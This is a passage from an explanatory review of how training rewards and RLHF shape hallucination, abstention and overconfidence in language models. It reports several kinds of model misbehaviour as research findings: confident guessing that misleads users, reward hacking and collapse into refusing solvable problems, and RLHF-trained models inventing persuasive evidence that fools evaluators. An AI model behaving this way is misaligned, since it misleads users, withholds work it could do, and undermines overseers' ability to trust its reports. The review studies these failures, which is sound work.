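One difficulty with this remedy is that people rarely state a penalty when they ask a question. Kalai and colleagues accept that tests without a stated rubric are closer to ordinary use. A model could learn to abstain when unsure if a prompt mentions points, but keep guessing if it doesn't. GPT-5 mini's switch from caution to guessing shows how strongly one instruction about scoring can alter behaviour. Testers could instead leave the penalty unstated and base it on the harm an error would do, so that the test also measures whether a model can judge the stakes. They would then have to agree on how harmful each error is.

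Sorting replies into correct, wrong and abstained also leaves no category for hedged answers. "I would guess 1837" gives the user more information than "I don't know" and is less misleading than a flat "1837". Kalai and colleagues say they would like tests to handle such answers, but their own scoring does not.

### The most accurate models of late 2026

The AA-Omniscience test, which Jackson and colleagues introduced in 2025, penalises wrong answers, and its results cover the newest models. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares commercial and open models, runs the test. Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. For this version, the firm removed questions that had become too easy and all 600 that it had previously published, so scores are not directly comparable with those from the original version.

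The main result is a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This is equivalent to a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, so answering raises a model's expected score only when its confidence is above 50%. As in the original version, the hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model did not answer correctly.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* puts Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The figures for the other models in the table come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Values marked "about" are calculated from rounded figures. The last column applies a penalty of 9 to the same answers.

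| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers to all questions | Net score | Score with a penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | about 12% | 67 | about −30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% | 48 | about −90 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 5% | 54 | about 15 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2% | 46 | about 30 |

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second to Fable 5.2 in accuracy. Its accuracy is therefore between about 65% and 77%, but a ranking by accuracy doesn't measure how often the model guesses. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had a hallucination rate of 50% on the same version of the test.

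The most accurate model, Fable 5.2, still guesses a lot. When it fails to give the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time, while Gemini 4 Argon almost always abstains or answers only in part. But Fable 5.2 fails on so few questions that it gives fewer wrong answers overall than Opus 5.5. Which model is best depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Fable 5.2 leads with a penalty of 1, is nearly level with the two Gemini models at about 3, and trails Argon, the leader, at 9. The models might have answered differently if told about the higher penalties.

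Guessing probably explains only a little of Fable 5.2's lead in accuracy. Carbon left about 37% of the questions unanswered or partly answered. If it had guessed on all of them and been right a tenth of the time, as GPT-5 mini was on SimpleQA, its accuracy would have been about 62%. If a quarter of its guesses had been right, its accuracy would have been about 67%, still well below Fable 5.2's 79%.

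Earlier results from the original version of the test show that accuracy and guessing can rise together or separately. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place in late 2025 with a hallucination rate of 88%. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 was 7 points more accurate than Opus 4.8, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it answered more often when uncertain, and its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 set an accuracy record of 67.2%. It attempted 93.4% of the questions, and Artificial Analysis (2026) calculated that its higher hallucination rate of 72.6% cancelled out the gain in accuracy over Fable 5.

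GPT-6 Astra showed the opposite change later that month. Its hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while its accuracy was 4 points higher (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Evidently, a developer can reduce guessing without reducing accuracy when the model also learns more. Reasoning effort can also matter, since Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate was 4% at its medium setting and 11% at its high one.

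A low hallucination rate doesn't require a capable model. LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters judging by its name, has one of the lowest rates on the current test, at 8%. OpenAI suggests this is possible because a small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model with some knowledge has to assess whether it has enough to answer.

### Whether the main tests have changed

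The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a prominent ranking that combines nine tests into a single score, now counts hallucination directly. In June 2026, it gave AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 8% and avoiding hallucination 4% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The October version raised these to 10% and 5%. Avoiding hallucination was already affecting scores in September, when Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed that model's gains on the index partly to fewer hallucinations.

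For a model with Argon's results, the two components together make a guess worthwhile only above about 50% confidence, much as the net score does. They work badly for a model as accurate as Fable 5.2, because an extra correct answer can lower its score. Suppose it gets 79 of 100 questions right, gets 12 wrong and abstains on 9. Accuracy then contributes 7.9 points to the index, and avoiding hallucination contributes 5 × (1 − 12/21), or about 2.14, for a total of 10.04. If the model instead answers one of those 9 questions correctly, accuracy contributes 8.0 points, but the other component falls to 5 × (1 − 12/20), or 2.0, and the total falls to 10.00. Using the net score instead would avoid this problem.

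Most of the index still gives a model no credit for abstaining when it does not know the answer. HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, makes up another 10% of the index. The model is asked for its confidence, but the score counts only correct answers. The programming tests also give no credit to a model that reports it could not solve the problem.

Some newer tests outside the index penalise false statements differently. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, gives no credit for a document that contains a material hallucination, even if the document meets every other requirement. Adding an invented detail to work that would otherwise pass is therefore risky. But if the work would fail anyway, an invented detail doesn't lower the score, and a model that reports it can't complete the task still gets zero.

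## Training runs that change the reward for not answering

The most direct test of whether rewards make models guess is to train copies of one model under different rewards. In these experiments, models rewarded only for correct answers nearly stopped abstaining. When abstaining scored better than a wrong answer, models abstained far more and gave far fewer false answers, but they usually lost some correct answers too. These results are the best evidence that rewards can cause confident errors. Most of the models were small, though, so it is unclear how much of the hallucination in commercial chatbots comes from their rewards.

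### Mathematics problems with no answer

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems. A correct answer earned 1 and anything else earned 0. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, but abstaining never earned a reward because every problem had an answer.

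After this training, all four models declined fewer unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The paper's headline result is a fall of more than 80% in refusal rates, but the models' average rates were only 0–20% before training, so a large relative fall can mean a drop of only a few percentage points.

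The remedy had a much larger effect. Song and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. In one unanswerable problem, a number is missing from a sequence of consecutive integers, but the problem no longer gives the sequence's starting point. The model with ordinary training assumed there were 18 integers and answered 37, while the model trained on the mixture replied that it didn't know.

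The table compares ordinary training with training on the mixture:

| Model | Declined, unanswerable word problems | Declined, unanswerable factual questions | Correct, school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

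The three larger models clearly learned to tell solvable mathematics problems from unsolvable ones, because they declined most of the unsolvable problems and lost little accuracy on the solvable ones. The factual results are harder to interpret because Song and colleagues tested answerable questions only in mathematics. A model that declined 99% of unanswerable factual questions might have declined most answerable ones too. The scoring also counted only the exact phrase "I don't know" as declining, which favours models trained to use it.

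The right share of unanswerable problems varied by model. A 1% share had little effect on any of them, and the smallest model needed 30%. At 50%, Llama's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 36% to 25%. Faulty problems may explain some of that drop, since a manual check found that about 13% of the altered problems did not meet the criteria for being unanswerable.

### Two-way and three-way rewards

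Suppose a model is 30% sure of an answer. Under a two-way reward that gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, answering earns 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4 on average and abstaining earns −1, so the model should guess. Under a three-way reward that gives 0 for an abstention, answering still earns −0.4 on average, so the model should abstain.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with each of these rewards. They used GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes a group of replies to each question and becomes more likely to give the kinds that score above the group's average. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the two-way reward gives every reply −1, so the model learns nothing from that group. The three-way reward scores the abstentions above average, so the model learns to abstain. If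 most replies are correct, abstentions score below average, and the model learns to answer.

The models trained on one set of factual questions and took tests on that set and three others. These are the average percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, in that order:

| Model | Before training | Two-way reward | Three-way reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no documents | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0.0 | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 |
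| Llama, retrieved documents | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2 | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 |
| Qwen, no documents | 22.7 / 61.4 / 15.9 | 28.6 / 70.6 / 0.8 | 18.6 / 12.9 / 68.5 |
| Qwen, retrieved documents | 38.6 / 46.5 / 14.9 | 47.9 / 50.1 / 2.0 | 37.6 / 14.6 / 47.8 |

Training with the two-way reward nearly eliminated abstention in all four cases. False answers rose by about 4 to 10 percentage points in three of them but fell for Llama with documents, because it answered many more questions correctly than before training.

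Compared with the two-way reward, the three-way reward prevented three to eight wrong answers for each correct answer lost. It also changed the effect of giving the models documents. Both models abstained less with documents than without, as Joren and colleagues found for other models. But under the three-way reward, wrong answers changed by less than 2 points, so correct answers rose by nearly as much as abstentions fell.

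Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining when Llama was given documents. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 make answering worthwhile above 25%, 50% and 75% confidence, respectively. As the reward rose, abstentions on the set of questions used for training rose from 15% to 24% to 34%, wrong answers fell from 27% to 19% to 16%, and correct answers fell from about 58% to 57% to 51%. The shift at each step is strong evidence that the reward itself changed the behaviour.

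*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) varies the penalty for a wrong answer instead, suggesting a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis. Its method trains a separate model for each penalty, which is inconvenient for a chatbot that handles both homework and medical questions. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) aims for one model with an adjustable confidence target.

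### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model can also give its best answer and state how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5 7B to attach a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 to each answer. With *c* equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

*c* − (*q* − *c*)².

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy. A model that is 30% sure and reports 30% confidence gets an average reward of 0.3 − (0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3²) = 0.09. If it reports 90% confidence instead, its average reward is −0.27.

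In general, a model that reports its true chance *p* of being right earns *p*² on average, so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. This result depends on the penalty. With a logarithmic penalty, another standard measure, the 30% answer would earn about −0.31, so the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0, which would earn 0.

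Damani and colleagues trained a model on questions that each came with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions had both of the paragraphs needed to answer them, a third had one, and a third had neither. They compared this model with one trained the ordinary way, with a reward only for correctness. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error, similar questions | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
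|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The confidence reward barely reduced accuracy. The model with ordinary training was 63% accurate and had a calibration error of 0.37, as one would expect if it reported nearly 100% confidence in every answer. Its training had not rewarded accurate confidence. Prompting it to analyse its uncertainty first lowered the error only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

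This reward gives no reason to abstain, because *p*² is never below zero. A developer could withhold answers below some confidence level, but an average error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tests means many false answers would still be above it.

### Whether reasoning training weakens abstention

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on questions that often have no definite answer. For example, one question asks how much of a drug to give a dog and includes the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. On questions where they should have abstained, two models with extra training in reasoning, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, did so less often than the models they were built from, with an average drop of 24%.

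Comparing released models this way gives weaker evidence about rewards than a controlled run. The extra training changed the example problems and the style and length of the replies at once. Both reasoning models also learned by imitating reasoning written by a stronger model, with no reward for correct answers at that stage. A reward may have shaped that stronger model, but the comparison doesn't test this.

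The Tülu 3 models provide better evidence because their developers released a version after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved while the models learned from example replies and human preferences, then got worse after reinforcement learning on mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers. However, the developers did not do a second run with a different reward, and the last stage also used different training questions.

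The reasoning models often expressed uncertainty while working through a problem but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models detect internally that a problem is unsolvable but fail to abstain. If so, training needs to teach such models to report what they have already detected, which would help explain why a small share of unanswerable problems was enough for Song and colleagues. Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy but not its abstention, which got worse on one set of word problems.

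### Search agents that answer after a failed search

A search agent is a model that runs its own searches before it answers. If its training rewards only correct final answers, it gets no reward for reporting that the search failed.

Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, tested this by hiding passages from a collection of 21 million until their search system could no longer find one that gave the answer to a question. When allowed to abstain, Qwen2.5 7B did so on 47% of these questions. They then trained the model with a reward for exactly matching the correct answer. Within 100 training steps, abstentions fell to 3–14% across three runs.

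The 47% figure overstates how well the untrained model recognised a failed search, because every model in this part of the study abstained only 5–10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was available. The untrained model must therefore also have declined many questions it could have researched. Training seems to have mainly removed a general readiness to abstain, rather than an ability to notice missing evidence.

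*BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar change between Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and ReSearch, a search agent that other researchers built from that model using a reward for correctness. Abstentions fell from 18.75% to 3.65%, and accuracy rose from 41% to 51%. The comparison used only 80 questions, and wrong answers rose from about 32 to about 36.

During training, an agent can stop searching but keep answering. *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026) describes a system whose reward depended on the final answer. Between training steps 300 and 400, the share of attempts without any search rose from 0.5% to 100%. On 20,000 test questions, the system never searched but gave a final answer to 99% of them. The researchers did not isolate which training choice caused this.

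Yang and colleagues also found that adding documents to the collection can mislead an agent even if it reads no more text. They added paraphrased copies of a false claim and left the original evidence in place. One copy overturned 29–48% of the agents' previously correct answers, and eight overturned 58–73%. The agents saw only the top three passages from each search, so the copies displaced the evidence. One agent, Search-R1, also stopped after an average of 1.9 searches instead of 2.5.

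When an agent found the original evidence, eight copies misled it about as often as one. In this experiment, additional copies caused errors mainly by keeping better material out of the context. Training for correctness made the problem slightly worse, since eight copies overturned 66% of Search-R1's correct answers, compared with 61% for the model it was built from.

Yang and colleagues' remedy first trains the agent on examples of searches that continue past the copies. It then rewards the agent for finding the original evidence, answering correctly and abstaining when justified, and penalises wrong answers. For Qwen2.5 7B, the share of correct answers that eight copies overturned fell to 29–31%. The agent still found the original evidence only 26–27% of the time, though this was nearly four times as often as before.

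### When the reward makes a model abstain too much

Liu and colleagues tried giving 0.5 for every "I don't know", with up to 1 for a correct answer. They then restricted the bonus to questions that the model had failed in all eight of its attempts. They also switched it off for most of the early training, and later for questions on which the attempts still varied widely. These are the average results for a search agent with 3 billion parameters:

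| Reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 45.1% | 54.9% | 0% |
| Bonus for every abstention | 30.6% | 16.3% | 53.1% |
| Restricted bonus | 44.8% | 38.4% | 16.8% |

The zero in the first row is probably due to the prompt as well as the reward, because untrained models also never abstained unless they were invited to in the prompt.

Liu and colleagues call the result in the second row reward hacking, meaning that the model exploited the reward without doing the task. But the reward is Wei and colleagues' three-way reward on a different scale, with added partial credit for nearly correct answers and a penalty for bad formatting. Both rewards make answering worthwhile only above 50% confidence, so a model that gets fewer than half the questions right should abstain often.

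If a wrong answer cancels out a correct one, the second row scores 14 and the third scores 6. Liu and colleagues use a measure that penalises abstention more heavily, on which the third row scores 51 and the second scores 45. The restricted bonus also led to some unnecessary abstentions. For about a quarter of the questions that the agents trained with it declined to answer, the agent trained only for correctness found the answer at least once in five attempts.

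Other runs failed. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded answers with a simple rule-based checker, Llama abstained on about 96% of questions and got essentially none right. This was probably because the checker rejected correct answers with unexpected wording, which made every answer risky. *KARL* (2026) describes how such a collapse can become permanent. Once every reply in a group is an abstention, they all receive the same score, so the model has nothing left to learn from.

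The arithmetic of GRPO can also make a mild penalty act like a severe one. The standard version divides each reply's distance from the group's average score by the standard deviation of the scores. In a group with two abstentions and six wrong answers, each abstention therefore ends up with 1.73 and each wrong answer with −0.58, whether the penalty for an error is 0.1 or 10. Yang and colleagues found that with a penalty of 0.1, which should make answering worthwhile above 9% confidence, the model abstained on 61–79% of answerable questions within 50 steps. Removing the division restored control over how cautious the model became.

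In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) offer a rule for predicting whether a model trained with a fixed reward for "I don't know" will collapse into declining most problems. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, where it was right about 70% of the time when it answered. Under their rule, an abstention should therefore earn less than 0.7 if a correct answer earns 1. No run within this limit collapsed. In some runs that exceeded it, the model ended up declining at least 80% of the problems, although it could originally have solved most of them.

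*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) instead adjusts the reward for abstaining to each question, making it higher when the model is less likely to be right. It also lowers this reward when needed to prevent collapse.

### Larger models and commercial training

Most of the models in these experiments have between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. The largest that Wei and colleagues trained with the three-way reward was Llama 3.3 70B. Its wrong answers fell from 28.6% to 21.0% while its correct answers stayed at about 51%, so more abstention doesn't always reduce accuracy. But the improvement was much smaller than for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, and no run at this size used the two-way reward for comparison.

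The tests also consist mostly of short questions with one correct answer, which a program or another model can grade easily. A long report may contain hundreds of claims, some certain and some doubtful, and a single score for answering or abstaining gives little guidance about which claims to leave out.

Frontier developers publish little about how they score abstentions during training. GPT-6 Astra's drop in hallucination, for example, could have come from a three-way reward or from new training examples, and outsiders can't tell which from test scores.

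## Human raters, reward models and confident wording

Many requests, such as those for advice or a long explanation, have no answer key, so developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose between pairs of replies, a reward model learns from those choices how to score replies, and developers train the language model on the scores. If people tend to choose replies that sound sure, this training could reward confident wording whether or not the answer is right.

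RLHF could make false answers more fluent, more confident or more frequent, and these effects are easy to confuse. Suppose a model says that the capital of Vanuatu might be Luganville, when it is Port Vila. Training could make the reply more fluent by adding a smooth explanation, or more confident by removing the "might". Removing the "might" presents the wrong guess as fact, but the model is wrong just as often as before. Wrong answers become more frequent only if the model names Luganville where it would once have named Port Vila or said it didn't know. There is good evidence that reward models favour confident wording and that training can pass this preference on to the language model. The evidence that RLHF makes wrong answers more frequent is much weaker, and in several experiments RLHF made models more accurate.

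### Raters mark down hedging

Kaitlyn Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined four sets of comparisons that developers had used to train an open reward model. Expressions of doubt, such as "I'm not sure", appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. They also chose plain texts 9% more often than texts with emphatic phrases like "I'm 100% certain".

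A preference for plain statements is enough to mislead people, because they read plain statements as confident. In a trivia experiment, 25 people saw only the opening words of an answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time when the opening was plain or emphatic, and chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time when it expressed doubt. Confident errors also hurt later performance. In a longer game, participants who saw five confident errors early on averaged 86% in the later rounds, where the wording matched the accuracy. Participants who had instead seen five correct answers in doubtful wording averaged 98% in their later rounds.

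The comparison data can't show that raters dislike hedging itself, because hedged replies may also be worse. When Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues prompted nine models to express their certainty on multiple-choice questions, 53% of the emphatic answers were right, compared with 32% of the hedged ones. A rater who marks down hedged replies will therefore often be marking down wrong ones.

Later analyses suggest that the pattern persists. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* covers six widely used datasets and lists dislike of uncertainty among the concepts that predict raters' choices. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, studied seven datasets and found that preferences vary a good deal between them. Users of LMArena, a site where people vote between two models' replies, tended to vote against refusals. Those votes are weaker evidence about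 abstention, since a model may refuse for safety reasons.

The way developers collect ratings may contribute to confident wording. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that raters under time pressure may judge by superficial features, and that a forced choice hides the rater's uncertainty. It recommends giving raters an "unsure" option.

Developers can also change what counts as a good reply. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) includes a five-level rubric for honesty about uncertainty. The lowest level is for confident answers that are entirely wrong, the middle one includes "I don't know", and the highest includes correct, confident answers. If the levels are worth 1 to 5 points, a confident answer with a chance *p* of being right earns 1 + 4*p* points on average. That is more than the 3 points for "I don't know" only when *p* is above 50%, the same threshold as in Wei and colleagues'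 three-way reward.

### Reward models score the same answer higher when it sounds sure

Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues also tested the reward model trained on those four datasets, using the opening words of answers about capital cities. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The scores reflect wording alone because the model was given only fragments such as "I think it's", whereas reward models normally score complete replies.

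In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took complete replies and added a random stated confidence of 7–10 to one copy of each and 0–3 to another. Both models in their main test consistently favoured the copy with the higher number. This is reasonable for a good reply, but the models did the same for replies that the dataset marks as the worse of a pair.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found the same bias in five newer reward models. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some answers. All five models scored a wrong answer higher without this hedge than with it. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. Because the answers themselves stayed the same, this test avoids the main weakness of the comparison data.

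One of the five is the older reward model that Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues had tested. The other four were at or near the top of a leading ranking of reward models. All five are open, and the largest have about 8 billion parameters, so the test doesn't show how strong the bias is in the reward models behind commercial chatbots.

Fein and colleagues reduced the bias without retraining the reward models. They found the average difference between a model's internal activity on hedged and direct answers, then removed that component before the model computed a score. Afterwards, each model favoured direct wording when it had ranked the answers correctly and hedged wording when it had not. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

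A similar correction for stated confidence (low, medium or high) gave less consistent results. For one reward model, the correlation between the confidence level it favoured and whether it had picked the right answer rose from 0.18 to 0.39. For another, the same correction at full strength lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, probably because it removed useful information along with the bias.

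### More confidence and more accuracy

Leng and colleagues compared released models before and after preference training and found that the trained versions reported high confidence more often. They then trained Llama 3 8B in two separate runs with an ordinary reward model. In one run, no training prompt asked for a confidence score, while in the other, a quarter of the single-turn prompts did, so the reward model scored the stated confidence along with the answer.

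The table gives accuracy and then average stated confidence when the model answered directly. Each confidence figure is the accuracy plus the calibration error, which equals the average stated confidence if the model was overconfident at every level.

| Test | Before RLHF | After RLHF | After RLHF with confidence requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 12% / 98% | 11% / 99% | 10% / 100% |
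| Science questions | 87% / 97% | 91% / 98% | 90% / 100% |
| Common sense | 72% / 93% | 76% / 94% | 77% / 100% |
| Popular misconceptions | 41% / 87% | 47% / 89% | 44% / 99% |
| Counting objects | 48% / 99% | 49% / 100% | 50% / 100% |
| Professional knowledge | 48% / 91% | 50% / 91% | 50% / 100% |

Ordinary RLHF raised accuracy on five of the six tests and raised stated confidence by no more than 2 points. On four tests, accuracy rose by more than confidence, so the model became less overconfident. When the model could reason before answering, its accuracy on school mathematics rose from 55% to 74%. The scoring did not count abstentions separately, so a gain in accuracy only roughly indicates a fall in false answers. Still, these results are clear evidence that preference training need not make a model less truthful.

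The last column is the best evidence that a biased reward model causes overconfidence. Once the reward model could score stated confidence, the language model reported near-certainty on every test, although its accuracy was close to that of the ordinary run. On mathematics and counting, the calibration error exactly equals the share of wrong answers, as it would if the model reported full confidence every time. Mistral 7B changed in the same direction, but by less.

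Leng and colleagues also trained a reward model to favour high confidence on the better reply of each pair and low confidence on the worse one. Using it in RLHF lowered the calibration error on the common-sense questions from 0.17 to 0.12, while accuracy stayed at about 77%. Preference training therefore does not have to make models overconfident.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) made Llama 3.1 8B overconfident by changing its training data. They rewrote the replies to 5% of the fine-tuning prompts to sound overconfident. For 5% of the prompts in the preference data, they added pairs in which the preferred reply was overconfident and the rejected one was neutral. A small share of examples can evidently set a model's tone, but these pairs were designed to teach overconfidence. In the data that Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues examined, hedging was only slightly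 more common in rejected texts than in chosen ones.

### Evaluators with three minutes to decide

A model can also become more convincing without saying that it is confident. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with a reading task and a programming task. In the reading task, a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B chose between two answers to a question about a story of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the story. They earned twice as much for a correct judgement as for a wrong one. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

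The table shows how often they approved wrong outputs, counting only problems that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences between chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed, so RLHF mostly made errors more convincing here. The model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, its arguments sometimes contradicted themselves or cited something irrelevant, and evaluators noticed. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence, such as statistics, was more persuasive. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often.

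Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found serious problems with the reading task. They report that the program had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of them no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward model didn't receive the story at all. The original study's first author told them that withholding the story followed earlier work in which the judges also lacked the full story, but those judges had other ways to check an argument.

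Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with full stories, the newer Llama 3.1, and reasoning before each answer. With a reward model trained on general preferences, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing, so most of the gain came from having the full story.

This is good evidence that preference training can reduce factual error when both the model and the reward model have the information they need. But it covers only one of the three settings, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations, so people might still approve more of the remaining errors. The original result is also relevant to failed retrieval, because the model had insufficient context, had to choose an answer anyway, and was rewarded by a judge that couldn't check the answer.

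*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF systematically increased indifference to truth in versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. This supports the general concern, but a model can become more indifferent to truth without giving more false answers. Both models are also older than the Llama 3.1 that Chandna and colleagues used.

### Larger models that answer instead of avoiding the question

The best-known evidence that training replaces non-answers with false answers comes from *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, a study in *Nature* by Lexin Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024). They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on sums, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions, and practical jobs such as reformatting a timetable. They classed each reply as correct, incorrect or avoidant, with avoidant covering refusals, evasions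 and any other output that is not an answer.

Larger models and those with further training after pretraining gave more correct answers. But the further training also made models avoid answering much less often, and GPT-4 almost never did. Incorrect answers replaced much of this avoidance. Among replies that were not correct, the share that were wrong rather than avoidant rose sharply. Models did not reliably avoid answering more often on harder questions, where doing so would have been most useful. People who checked the outputs often accepted wrong ones as correct, and this mistake was reasonably rare only for easy sums and a wider range of anagrams.

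Much of the avoidance that disappeared after the early models had been text that nobody could interpret as an answer, rather than admissions of ignorance. Lexin Zhou and colleagues found that such admissions made up a larger share of the later models' avoidance. A model that stops producing irrelevant text and starts attempting the question will give more wrong answers even if its knowledge and its willingness to admit ignorance stay the same.

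The study also doesn't show that human preferences alone caused the change. The further training combined several methods, and for the BLOOM models it used examples of tasks without any human comparisons. Wrong answers became more common with scale even among models with no further training. Lexin Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers penalised hedging because they wanted models to look diligent. This is plausible, but their comparison of finished models didn't test it.

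Researchers later collected dozens of examples of o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models attempting questions beyond their abilities. These examples show that the failure persisted in those models, but not how common it was. By late 2026, its frequency varied widely between the leading models on the AA-Omniscience test. GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than its predecessor and guessed much less, so more capable models no longer always shift from avoiding questions to answering them wrongly.
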